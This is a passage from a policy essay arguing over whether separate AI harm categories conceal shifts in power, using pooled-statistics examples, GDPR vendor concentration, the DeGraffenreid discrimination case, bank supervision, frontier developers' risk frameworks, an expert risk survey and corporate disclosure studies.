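A silo is a harm category that has its own staff, measures and rules, and nobody is responsible for combining its findings with those of other categories. The three agencies in the invented case are silos. The MIT coders' rule of filing each entry in one place produces categories that are only headings, and anyone with the database can regroup the entries in an afternoon.

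The distinction between categories and silos affects the remedy. A government can keep every category and still end the silos by assigning someone to analyze the categories together, with the data and time to do it. Merging the headings would achieve little if the three agencies still didn't share information. Silos also don't always hide a joint change, since outsiders can combine information that officials don't. An argument against silos is therefore not necessarily an argument against taxonomies, and a critic of a taxonomy still has to show that some organization has built its staff and rules around the headings.

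### Totals and overlaps

Accurate reports on every category can still leave out how the harms combine. In a town of 1,000 people, five harms might each affect 100 people: a wrongly refused loan, a leak of medical data, a scam, a lost job and a false match by police face recognition. If nobody suffers more than one harm, 500 people suffer one each. If the same people suffer all five, 100 people are harmed and the other 900 are not. If each harm strikes at random, about 410 people suffer at least one and only about nine suffer three or more. The rate recorded in each category is 10% in all three cases.

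Five separate fixes may be enough in the town where 500 people have one problem each. In the town where 100 people have all five, someone should also find out what those people have in common. Each harm is probably worse there because of the others, since it is harder to recover from a scam without a job or a loan.

Gains can overlap in the same way. Suppose the leading supplier in each of five markets has 60% of sales. The leaders could be five different companies or the same one, and a customer who quarrels with a company that leads all five markets has far fewer alternatives. These overlaps are easier to spot than overlaps among victims because market reports normally name the leading companies. To find people who suffer several harms, agencies would have to link individuals' records, which privacy law may restrict for good reasons. Surveying one sample of residents about all five harms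 would avoid this problem, but the results would depend on what people notice and remember.

### Weak signals

One common rule for monitoring an indicator is to ignore any reading less than 1.96 standard deviations from normal. The standard deviation measures how much the indicator usually varies, and chance alone produces a departure of at least 1.96, up or down, about one time in 20. Suppose five offices monitor one indicator each, and in the same year all five indicators are 1.2 standard deviations above normal. Each office applies the rule correctly and reports nothing unusual.

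An analyst who pools the indicators adds the five departures, which gives 6, and divides by the standard deviation of the sum. If the errors are independent, the variance of the sum is 5, and the pooled result is 6/√5, or 2.68. That is well above the threshold, because chance seldom pushes five unrelated indicators in the same direction at once, so the analyst detects a change that every office missed.

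The result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If they correlate at 0.3, the variance of the sum rises from 5 to 11 and the pooled result falls to 6/√11, or 1.81, so the analyst should report nothing unusual either. A correlation of about 0.22 is enough to bring the result down to the threshold. Shared error of that size could easily arise with AI harms. For example, if all five offices count complaints, a year of alarming news about AI could push up all five counts even if the systems had not changed.

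The direction of each change also affects the pooled result. If one of the five indicators were 1.2 standard deviations below normal and the other four 1.2 above, the pooled result would be only 1.61, even with independent errors. Leaving out the indicator that was below normal would make the result stronger but the test less reliable. Someone who looked through 50 independent indicators in an ordinary year would expect about six to be at least 1.2 above normal by chance, and could make the evidence look strong by pooling only those. Anyone who pools evidence of a power shift should therefore choose the indicators, and decide which direction counts, before looking at the data.

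The offices could instead lower their own thresholds to 1.2, but that would cause too many false alarms. With five independent indicators and nothing wrong, at least one office would raise an alarm, for a rise or a fall, in about 73% of years.

A sound pooled result is evidence only that the indicators as a group have moved more than chance would explain. The analyst would still have to show that one process caused the changes, because five unrelated causes could produce the same 2.68 as a single shift in power.

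### When a remedy has side effects elsewhere

An office that measures only the kind of harm it is responsible for can also miss other harms that its remedies cause. European privacy law is a well-measured example. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since 25 May 2018, requires organizations to limit the personal data they process and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. An obvious way for websites to share less data was to use fewer vendors, the outside companies that do jobs such as placing advertisements and counting visitors.

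In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined which vendors the websites dropped. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts the site's vendors, so software can record which ones the site uses. The researchers started with the 2,000 most visited sites in the United States, in Canada and in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, plus the 2,000 most visited worldwide. After removing duplicates and sites that never loaded, they had 27,303 sites. They scanned these 14 times between late May and early December 2018, each time through a connection that appeared to be in France.

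One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline. This was good news for anyone concerned only with privacy, since fewer companies were receiving visitors' data.

The market became more concentrated after the cuts. Johnson and his co-authors measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four companies has an index of 2,500, and a monopoly has 10,000. Across all vendors the index rose 17%, from 146 to 171. In advertising, where sites cut the most vendors, it rose 25%. Google and Facebook account for the overall increase, because without them the index fell slightly. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of the two,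 98.9% kept Google.

In advertising, the two biggest vendors gained market share even though they lost business. The figures imply that they lost roughly an eighth of their links to websites, while the other vendors lost more than a quarter. Whether the larger share gave the two more power depends on how easily websites could still have left them, and Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices or other conduct that might show whether they had gained power.

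The study also had no control group, because many sites outside Europe changed how they treated visitors in response to the GDPR, and it included only one scan before the deadline. The timing of the drop makes the GDPR the likely cause of the short-run change. Later changes are harder to interpret, since sites had been adding vendors for years. By the end of 2018, the average number of vendors and the overall index had returned to their starting levels, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators had issued no fines in this industry by then, so the rebound may partly reflect weak enforcement. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose after the law took effect.

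Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have favoured large vendors because those vendors offered a better product or seemed the safer legal choice. Buyers of AI systems could reason the same way about rules on privacy, bias or security, but the study covered only web tools and did not test this. Having separate regulators slowed the response in this case but did not hide the problem. Economists noticed the side effect quickly, and in 2021 Britain's competition and privacy regulators issued a joint statement that acknowledged the tension between their aims and promised closer cooperation.

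### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

In an older example from American discrimination law, a court refused to combine two categories. The facts come from the Eighth Circuit's 1977 appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. Until May 1970, General Motors kept women out of most production work at its St. Louis plant, citing state limits on women's working hours. It employed women to make seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black, and the only Black woman at the plant before 1970 was a janitor. The company then hired six Black women for production jobs in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973.

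In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut its workforce there from 8,561 to 6,378. Its agreement with the union required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first, and it laid off everyone hired after 24 May 1968. Every Black woman except the janitor lost her job. Five of them sued the company and the union, arguing that the seniority rule perpetuated past discrimination.

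In 1976, the trial court told the plaintiffs that they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had employed women for years, and it wanted to merge the race claim with another lawsuit against the company. The judge worried that recognizing Black women as a protected class would open a "Pandora's box" of further combinations.

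Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, made the case famous. The women General Motors had hired earlier were white, so their hiring was not evidence of how the company treated Black women. Crenshaw argued that the court had in effect based its definition of sex discrimination on white women's experience and its definition of race discrimination on Black men's, and so protected Black women only where their experience matched one or the other. The article compares discrimination to traffic at an intersection, where an accident may involve cars from one direction or from several at once. The case is another example of the overlap problem, because the number of women and the number of Black employees can both look acceptable when a company employs almost no Black women.

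Adding a category for Black women may not solve the problem, as another of Crenshaw's cases shows. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman accused her employer of discriminating in promotions. The company's figures showed a large gap between men and women and a smaller one between Black and white men. Because Moore had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the courts would not let her represent all women, and she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. There were so few Black women that two more promotions would have produced the expected number, so the court found no proof of discrimination.

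Crenshaw acknowledged that the two complaints look inconsistent, since one court ignored how Black women differed from other women and the other made too much of it. She answered that Black women can suffer discrimination in several ways, and a court should not make them choose one in advance. For AI frameworks, the Moore case is a warning about relying on a separate heading for power. If the people responsible for that heading may use only evidence filed under it, they could have too little to show anything, even when there is plenty of evidence under privacy and labour.

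On appeal, the Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning, but it still upheld the dismissal of the claims under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. The Supreme Court had meanwhile ruled that a neutral seniority system was legal even if it preserved the effects of discrimination from before that law. The Eighth Circuit sent part of the case back, including the question of race discrimination. Describing what had happened to the women required recognizing the combined claim, but even if the trial judge had done so, they would probably still have lost on the seniority rule. The categories could also change. Crenshaw notes that other courts, including an appeal court in 1980, accepted that Title VII protects Black women.

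The analogy with AI is imperfect in several ways. The plaintiffs knew what had happened to them, could identify one employer and one rule, and had personnel records that gave everyone's race, sex and date of hire. A shift in power through AI might involve hundreds of companies and no shared records, and many of those who lost influence might never notice. Race and sex are also characteristics of people, whereas privacy and misinformation are kinds of effect, so their intersection may not correspond to any group. Finally, the trial court's categories had legal force. People who write an AI taxonomy cannot forbid anyone to combine its headings, although a regulator that wrote those headings into law might come close.

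### Supervising banks one at a time

Banking offers a closer parallel, because officials there had separate reports on individual institutions and needed to judge the whole. Crockett (2000) described the problem in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech to bank supervisors eight years before the financial crisis. He was then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Micro-prudential supervision aims to keep each institution from failing, while macro-prudential supervision aims to limit the damage to the economy when large parts of the financial system get into trouble together. Crockett compared the first to an investor who checks every security separately and the second to one who checks how the whole portfolio performs.

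The first approach can miss the danger. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is about one in 41 million. If all ten have made the same bets and fail together, the chance is one in 100. A supervisor who examines each bank separately finds a 1% risk for each bank in both cases.

Crockett was mainly concerned with behaviour that is sensible for one bank but harmful when all banks do it. In a recession, a careful bank lends less. If every bank lends less, the recession deepens, more borrowers default, and the careful banks end up with worse loans. No inspector would tell a single bank to lend more freely for the sake of the economy, so bank-by-bank supervision leaves no one responsible for the problem.

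Adding up the individual reports would not have been enough either. Crockett observed that measured risk tends to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when high asset prices make borrowers seem safe and banks set aside little for losses. The banks' reports would therefore all understate risk for the same reason. Shared error can also produce a false alarm, as in the example of the five indicators. A system-wide supervisor needs a theory of how booms turn into crises as well as the reports, and anyone combining findings about AI would likewise need an account of how power shifts.

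Looking at the whole system can also be a reason to intervene less. Crockett thought that supervisors who focused on individual banks also tried to do too much, because occasional bank failures are normal and protecting every bank weakens market discipline. By analogy, someone who looked at AI across categories might decide that some local harms matter less to the distribution of power than the offices responsible for them believe.

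Two years before the worst of the financial crisis, *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability* (Knight, 2006), by Crockett's successor at the BIS, reported progress but also remaining analytical, institutional and political obstacles. After the crash, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had seen it coming, and the British Academy held a forum of economists, officials and bankers. *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy, 2009) is a letter to her summarizing the discussion. One major bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but they and their counterparts elsewhere mostly studied individual parts of the financial business. Besley and Hennessy wrote that people seemed to be doing their own jobs well, but together they had built up connected imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction".

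That passage describes silos almost exactly, but the same letter also contains evidence that the danger was not simply hidden. Many people foresaw a crisis, though not its timing or exact form, and the BIS and the Bank of England had issued warnings. But most people trusted the banks, politicians wanted light regulation, and households, companies and the government were all benefiting from the boom. The letter also questions whether the authorities had the tools to stop it. Better sharing of information would have helped only if someone also had the will and the means to act on it. The letter is limited as an account of causes because it reports what participants thought in hindsight and does not test competing explanations.

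Governments have used system-wide measures much more since 2008. They now cap mortgages relative to the borrower's income or the value of the house, and require banks to build up extra capital for bad times. *Macroprudential Policy Effects* (Biljanovska, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a review for the International Monetary Fund, found good evidence that such measures slow the growth of credit and house prices while reducing economic output only slightly in the short run. The evidence also suggests that they make economies more resilient to financial shocks, though the review calls for more research on this. Tightening has diminishing returns, and past a certain point it becomes costly.

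When rules restrain banks, some of the risk moves elsewhere as borrowers turn to non-bank or foreign lenders, so Biljanovska and colleagues recommend effective regulation of those lenders as well. Gelos (2023), a co-author of the review who had since moved to the BIS, told a conference that system-wide policy works and that governments use it too little, but that regulation of non-banks was still unfinished. Fell (2026), in *House price booms and policy choices* for the European Central Bank, was still comparing which instruments work best in a housing boom. The record gives the fourth premise some support, since supervisors who took responsibility for the whole system did adopt different measures, and those measures had effects. It cannot show that the measures would have prevented the 2008 crisis.

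Bank supervisors have advantages that people who study AI and power cannot count on. Banks report their assets and debts in money, so supervisors can add up exposures and trace who owes what to whom. Power has no such unit, and nobody can subtract a loss of privacy from a gain in bargaining strength. Supervisors can also check their models against records of many earlier crises, and they have legal authority over the institutions they study. They agree that they want to avoid a banking collapse, which is plainly bad and hard to miss once it begins. A shift in power, however, may be too gradual to produce an obvious moment of failure, and those who gain from it may consider it an improvement.

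## What current frameworks and disclosures cover and omit

Public documents partly show whether AI harms are assessed separately. Developers publish the risks they intend to assess, governments publish laws and proposals, and listed companies must disclose risks to investors. The developers' documents only partly support the view that separate assessment is common. At the leading companies, some people review all the assessed risks together, but the list is short and barely covers power.

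### The risks developers agree to assess

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI*, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. The code's safety chapter applies to models and not to the AI systems that others build on them, so a hiring tool based on such a model would fall under different rules.

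A company that signs the GPAI Code of Practice begins by listing what its model might put at risk. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a commentary by a Dutch organisation, it has to consider five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, and the Code's appendix also mentions concentration of power. The Code singles out four risks, which the *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample document from the evaluation organisation METR, lists as cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company then adds any other systemic risks it finds.

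A company therefore includes power concentration in its assessment only if it decides that its own model causes such concentration on a large scale. It would then be reporting its own success as a danger. The Act's narrow definition of systemic risk would also exclude many lawful monopolies.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the EU Code and a California law, covers only the same four risks. OpenAI defines the risks it looks for as foreseeable risks of severe harm, including any risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses "arising from a single incident". The definition leaves room for other severe harms, but gradual harms would not meet the single-incident test. If ten million workers lost bargaining power and each earned $1,000 a year less as a result, they would lose $10 billion a year, but the loss would not arise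 from a single incident.

Of the four risks, manipulation comes closest to covering power, because it includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. It is also the least developed, since OpenAI has set out three tiers of rising danger for each of the others but calls its work on manipulation exploratory. For manipulation, it expects monitoring after release to help more than testing beforehand.

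The new document exists mainly to satisfy regulators. OpenAI (2026) describes its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability counts under that framework only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A gradual shift in power could be severe and irreversible, but it would probably not count as measurable, since nobody has an agreed unit for it, and perhaps not as novel, since companies have often gained power from new technology. These criteria are sensible for a team deciding when to hold back a model, but they would exclude most structural change before anyone had sorted it into a category.

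The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has four thresholds. The first covers helping people with basic training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers helping well-funded teams invent new ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems in positions where they could commit serious sabotage. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic worries that very fast progress in fields such as energy, robotics or weapons could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power".

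Anthropic gives the balance of power as its reason for this threshold but does not measure it. For now, the company evaluates only research on AI itself. It will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. Either result would be important evidence about how fast power might shift, but would not show who was gaining it.

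The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar scope, covering weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned systems.

These lists have acquired some legal force, though a few companies chose the headings for their own use. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first in 2023, and the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

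### Who sees the whole list

The EU Code has companies assess risks one at a time. Its commitments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces, prescribe five steps for each identified risk. The company gathers general information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, estimates the risk, and continues to monitor after release. No step requires it to compare results across risks. The company must then decide whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must make people at every level responsible for managing them. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, notes that senior management should take on oversight where appropriate. The same few people will therefore usually see all the results, but the commitments do not oblige them to look for a common cause.

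Anthropic goes further by publishing a risk report every three to six months that assesses each threat, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and send it to the board and to a trust that helps govern the company. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. The four threats are not silos as defined here, because several people are responsible for judging them together.

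Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer's overall assessment need only cover four threats. In the hypothetical city with one software supplier, the evidence of a power shift was in hiring, privacy and wages, which the assessment need not consider. Anthropic leaves such matters to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The people who write a risk report may use that research, or anything else they find relevant, but the policy does not require them to. A better procedure for combining the four threats would still not connect catastrophic risks to other kinds of harm.

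Anthropic does address one kind of power more directly. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers show that even malicious insiders with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The suggested controls apply to everyone up to the chief executive. Anthropic presents the recommendation as a standard for the whole industry and says it cannot promise to meet it alone. In January 2026, the company also published a constitution setting out how its Claude models should behave, in which it instructs Claude not to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power.

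Both measures could help against a sudden coup, but neither would do much about a company that wins its market lawfully, or about workers who slowly lose the ability to quit. A rule about what a model may help with also doesn't assess the combined effects of the uses it allows. Claude could refuse to help every would-be dictator while customers who used it for ordinary work became dependent on a handful of suppliers.

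Although these lists omit power, at least one company looks beyond single models. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because it had concluded that overall danger depends on what many developers do. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural reasoning, applied to catastrophe rather than to the distribution of power.

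### What lawmakers write about and what experts fear

Governments could cover what developers leave out. A joint project between MIT and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares AI laws, standards and proposals with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. A language model read each document and rated how well it covered each subdomain. Mylius, Slattery and colleagues piloted the approach on more than 950 documents in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), and a 2026 CSET notice with the same title announces an update covering more than 1,000.

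The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the documents most often cover attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The five subdomains they cover least are the welfare of AI systems, risks from several interacting AI systems, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm.

In the MIT collection, 41% of the taxonomies have an entry on power centralization, but people who draft rules about AI seldom do much with it. This weakens the simplest version of the concealment claim, because the category exists and lawmakers can read about it.

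Most of the documents come from the United States, the majority of them federal, and many are proposals, so they can't show what the world's governments do about power, or even what American law in force requires. The language model also tended to overstate coverage in documents that used the vocabulary of governance, which may explain part of the high score for governance failure. This error is less of a problem for the score for power centralization, which was low despite the model's tendency to overstate coverage. A formal validation study was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *The MIT AI Governance Map* described the project, using a March 2026 snapshot of the documents.

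Experts on AI risk have different priorities from the drafters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi survey from late 2025, in which experts answered, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable but less tangible harm, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

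Power centralization had a mean severity of 3.47. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all had 3.49, and false information came fifth with 3.44, so the order within the top five means very little. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030 at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). They lowered this to 11% if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They expected such efforts to help more with competitive dynamics, lowering the chance from 16.6% to 7%. One expert thought power centralization would persist because the developers of AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

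All the experts in the study, whatever their specialism, were also asked to name the three risks that concerned them most. Power centralization ranked second, named by 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

These are opinions, and the experts who gave them may be unusually worried. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do, and in long-range forecasting studies, specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed more about power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, which have a track record. Because the MIT definition includes inequality, some of the 18.0% may reflect fear of inequality rather than of centralized power. But the researchers suspect that the severity scale made sudden security disasters easier to picture than gradual social change,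 which would have lowered the estimate.

The researchers also warn that they did not ask for the probability that several risks would occur together. The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on this overlap. Even with pragmatic mitigations, five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12% each, and inequality and power centralization at 11% each. If the five are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.88³ × 0.89², or about 46%. It is 12% if they overlap as much as the figures allow, and 58% if no two can occur together.

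The lowest of these figures would fit a world where one underlying process, such as a race between a few companies, drives all five. The survey did not collect the information needed to tell whether AI harms share a cause. The researchers acknowledge that some risks overlap or interact, "but our taxonomy forced distinct labels". This is a modest case of categories limiting what a study could find. The limit comes from the questionnaire, not from any institution, and a second survey could correct it by asking how likely one catastrophe would be given another.

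### What companies tell investors

American companies can face lawsuits if their annual reports mislead investors. A company registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose its material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold its securities. Defenders of this standard, called financial materiality, argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, and so affects investors too. Supporters of impact materiality want companies to disclose serious effects on others even if those effects never cost the company anything. Double materiality requires companies to disclose both financial risks and effects on others.

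In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether harms from AI appear in company filings. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the 24 MIT subdomains. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after, they checked whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing.

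In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of the first type of harm in its filings before the incident and did so again afterwards. The filings contained nothing matching the second, although losing that much traffic could threaten the outlets' survival and, with it, press freedom.

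The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of "social system harms". That group combines damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and power centralization. Companies had disclosed the risk type for two of the 40 power centralization incidents.

Disclosure of other harms has improved a great deal, as the share of incidents whose risk type the companies never disclosed shows:

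| Type of harm | Earlier incidents | Recent incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Differences in how much companies disclose do not fully explain the gap. Alphabet had warned in advance of the risk type in 66% of its system failures and in none of its social system harms. Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year to see how often filings would match incidents by chance. Earlier filings matched 29% of social system harms in the shuffled data, compared with 1% in the real data.

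Their explanation is that companies disclose a harm only when somebody can make them pay for it. People whose privacy a company violates can complain or sue. A society usually has no such claim when its news sources decline, and neither do citizens who each lose a little influence. The study can't confirm this explanation because it observed disclosures, not costs, and a company may have faced a cost without disclosing it. A company's growing power over its customers may also look like a strength to investors, at least until a competition authority objects.

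On this account, the omission has little to do with categories. Even if one Alphabet employee had read every internal report on search, advertising and press freedom, the company might not have warned of the harm to Turkish newspapers, because the employee would still have been deciding whether investors needed to know. The researchers favour remedies that would also leave the categories unchanged. They suggest double materiality, or fines from public authorities, which would turn harm to others into a financial risk. Competition authorities could impose such fines for power centralization, but government institutes that test AI models have no power to do so.

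The result for power is less certain than the headline figures. Forty incidents is a small number, and databases that record events are poorly suited to capturing gradual change. The databases depend on media coverage, which is skewed towards large English-speaking companies. The filings exclude private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The researchers searched only passages that mention AI or an AI technique, so they would not count a company's warning to investors about antitrust lawsuits if it didn't mention AI, even if the lawsuits concerned a product that runs on AI.

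### Two fields that rarely discuss each other

Regulators and companies take many of their categories from research, where a different division separates AI ethics from AI safety. Ethics researchers have mostly studied injustice and harms that people already suffer, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They took the ethics papers from that field's two main conferences and the safety papers from an existing collection, which they extended with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

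A language model scored each paper on how much it engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both fields. By this measure, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect problems from both fields, and 32 attacked the other field.

If one change in power affects both present discrimination and future catastrophes, a field that studies only one of them could easily miss it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how researchers can agree to divide the labour, with one group working on fairness and the other on alignment, and never discuss how their work interacts. Some problems then belong to neither group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found considerable common ground between the two fields, including concern about transparency and inadequate governance.

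The 95.4% figure probably overstates the division. Most research papers are narrow, and one on a fairer way to score loan applications would count as disengaged if it never mentioned AI safety, even if it had no reason to. The study doesn't compare these fields with another neighbouring pair, such as labour economics and public health, where the share could be just as high. The people may also be less divided than the papers, since the same policymaker can read both literatures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see some value in leaving the communities separate, because independent lines of research can preserve a diversity of views that a forced merger would lose.

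### Neglect without concealment

Power centralization is thus missing from the main company lists, rare in AI legislation and almost absent from securities filings, although experts consider it among the most serious risks. This is good evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that separate harm categories caused the neglect by concealing the risk. Environmental harm is also among the five subdomains that AI governance documents cover least, even though it is a distinct subject with established units, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide and litres of water, and can be noticed without combining several reports. A subject can therefore be rare in these documents without being hidden among the headings.

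One likely reason is that other laws already deal with concentrated power. Rules on emissions and water use apply to data centres whether or not they mention AI, and the same may be true of rules that limit concentrated power. The EU's treaties prohibit companies from abusing a dominant position in any market. Labour law protects trade unions, and election law in many countries limits what donors may spend. The MIT and CSET project would count none of these laws, because its collection is meant to contain only documents that directly address AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts' survey, assigns the dynamics behind persistent power centralization to competition policy, labour protections and governance arrangements "rather than developer safety teams". If that is right, it may be reasonable for companies to leave power centralization out of their frameworks.

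These older laws cover only part of the problem. Competition law generally punishes companies for abusing a monopoly or trying to gain one unfairly, but not for holding one they won with a better product. Labour law can protect a strike without ensuring that it still stops production. Limits on donations do not address a government's dependence on its software suppliers. Each body of law also tends to have its own authority, with its own staff, evidence and powers. These authorities may be clearer examples of silos than the safety teams at Anthropic or OpenAI. Even if power is covered elsewhere, it does not follow that anyone combines what the different authorities know.

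Self-interest is a simpler explanation for the companies' lists. A developer has good commercial reasons to prevent its model from helping a terrorist, and few to describe its own market position as a danger to society. Its managers might understand how jobs, data and market share are connected and still leave the connection out. If so, a regulator who wanted the subject covered would need to require it, because redesigning the headings would not be enough.

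Of the sources here, the expert survey comes closest to directly testing whether separate categories prevent people from seeing a shift in power. Its participants saw 24 separate headings, and nearly a quarter of them chose power centralization as a top concern, so the categories did not hide it from them. But these participants were specialists, and one of the headings included the word "power". An official working from the EU Code's four main risks, or from OpenAI's, would not see such a heading.

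## Reading bias, privacy, misinformation, labour and security as questions of power

An official whose list has no heading for power could still look for it under the existing headings. Some researchers recommend this because they think bias, privacy and similar concerns are already about power.

### What the principles of AI ethics have in common

The philosopher Rosalie Waelen argued in 2022 that AI ethics resembles a critical theory, the kind of social theory that the Frankfurt School began to develop in the 1930s. Critical theorists study who dominates whom in a society. They aim for emancipation, which means overcoming domination, and empowerment, which means increasing what people are able to do. Waelen examined the principles AI ethicists invoke most often and argued that each serves one or both of these aims. She took the principles from a 2019 comparison of 84 sets of AI guidelines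 by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, and privacy in 47.

Transparency means that people can find out and understand what happens to their data and how a system reached a decision about them. Waelen treats this knowledge and the control it makes possible as dispositional power, so on this view transparency empowers people. The argument depends on people gaining control as well as knowledge. A rejected loan applicant who learns the reason but can't correct the file or apply elsewhere is no more able to act than before.

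Fairness concerns relations between people. If police use a face recognition system that keeps mistaking members of one group for criminals, they exercise power directly over the people they stop. Waelen thinks fairness more often concerns systemic power, which works through institutions and rules. A demand for fairness is then a demand that AI not create or reinforce domination, which makes fairness a matter of emancipation.

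Privacy is the easiest of the five categories to read as a question of power, because philosophers commonly define it as control over one's information or over who has access to it, and control is a capacity. When a company collects and analyses someone's data without giving them a say, that person loses some dispositional power.

Waelen admits that the principles of avoiding harm and doing good are less strongly related to power. Describing a principle in terms of power also does not show that people value it for that reason. Someone can object to a stranger reading their diary, for example, even if the stranger will never act on it. The claim that separate harm categories hide a shift in power faces a further difficulty, because critics who speak of such a shift mean that somebody gains, while Waelen's account covers people who lose a capacity whether or not anyone else gains one.

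In a short 2020 essay in *Nature*, Pratyusha Kalluri, an AI researcher at Stanford University, proposed asking how an AI system shifts power instead of whether it is "fair" or "good". Kalluri thought those words were so loose that almost any system could qualify. The question about power is more useful for testing the claim that separate harm categories hide structural change, because a system may turn out to shift no power, or to shift it toward people who had little.

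### Repairing the errors and keeping the system

Mühlhoff (2025), in *The Ethics of AI*, gives an example in which a fairer system could leave Kalluri's question unanswered. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined its scores for 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as high risk but only 23% of white defendants. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. COMPAS's maker disputed the charge of bias, pointing out that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

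Mühlhoff calls the unequal errors second-degree bias. First-degree bias lies in the system's purpose and would remain even if every prediction came true. Poverty, neighbourhood and past discrimination affect who reoffends, so a tool that predicts reoffending accurately will still give Black defendants higher scores on average. Mühlhoff considers this reason enough to abolish the system.

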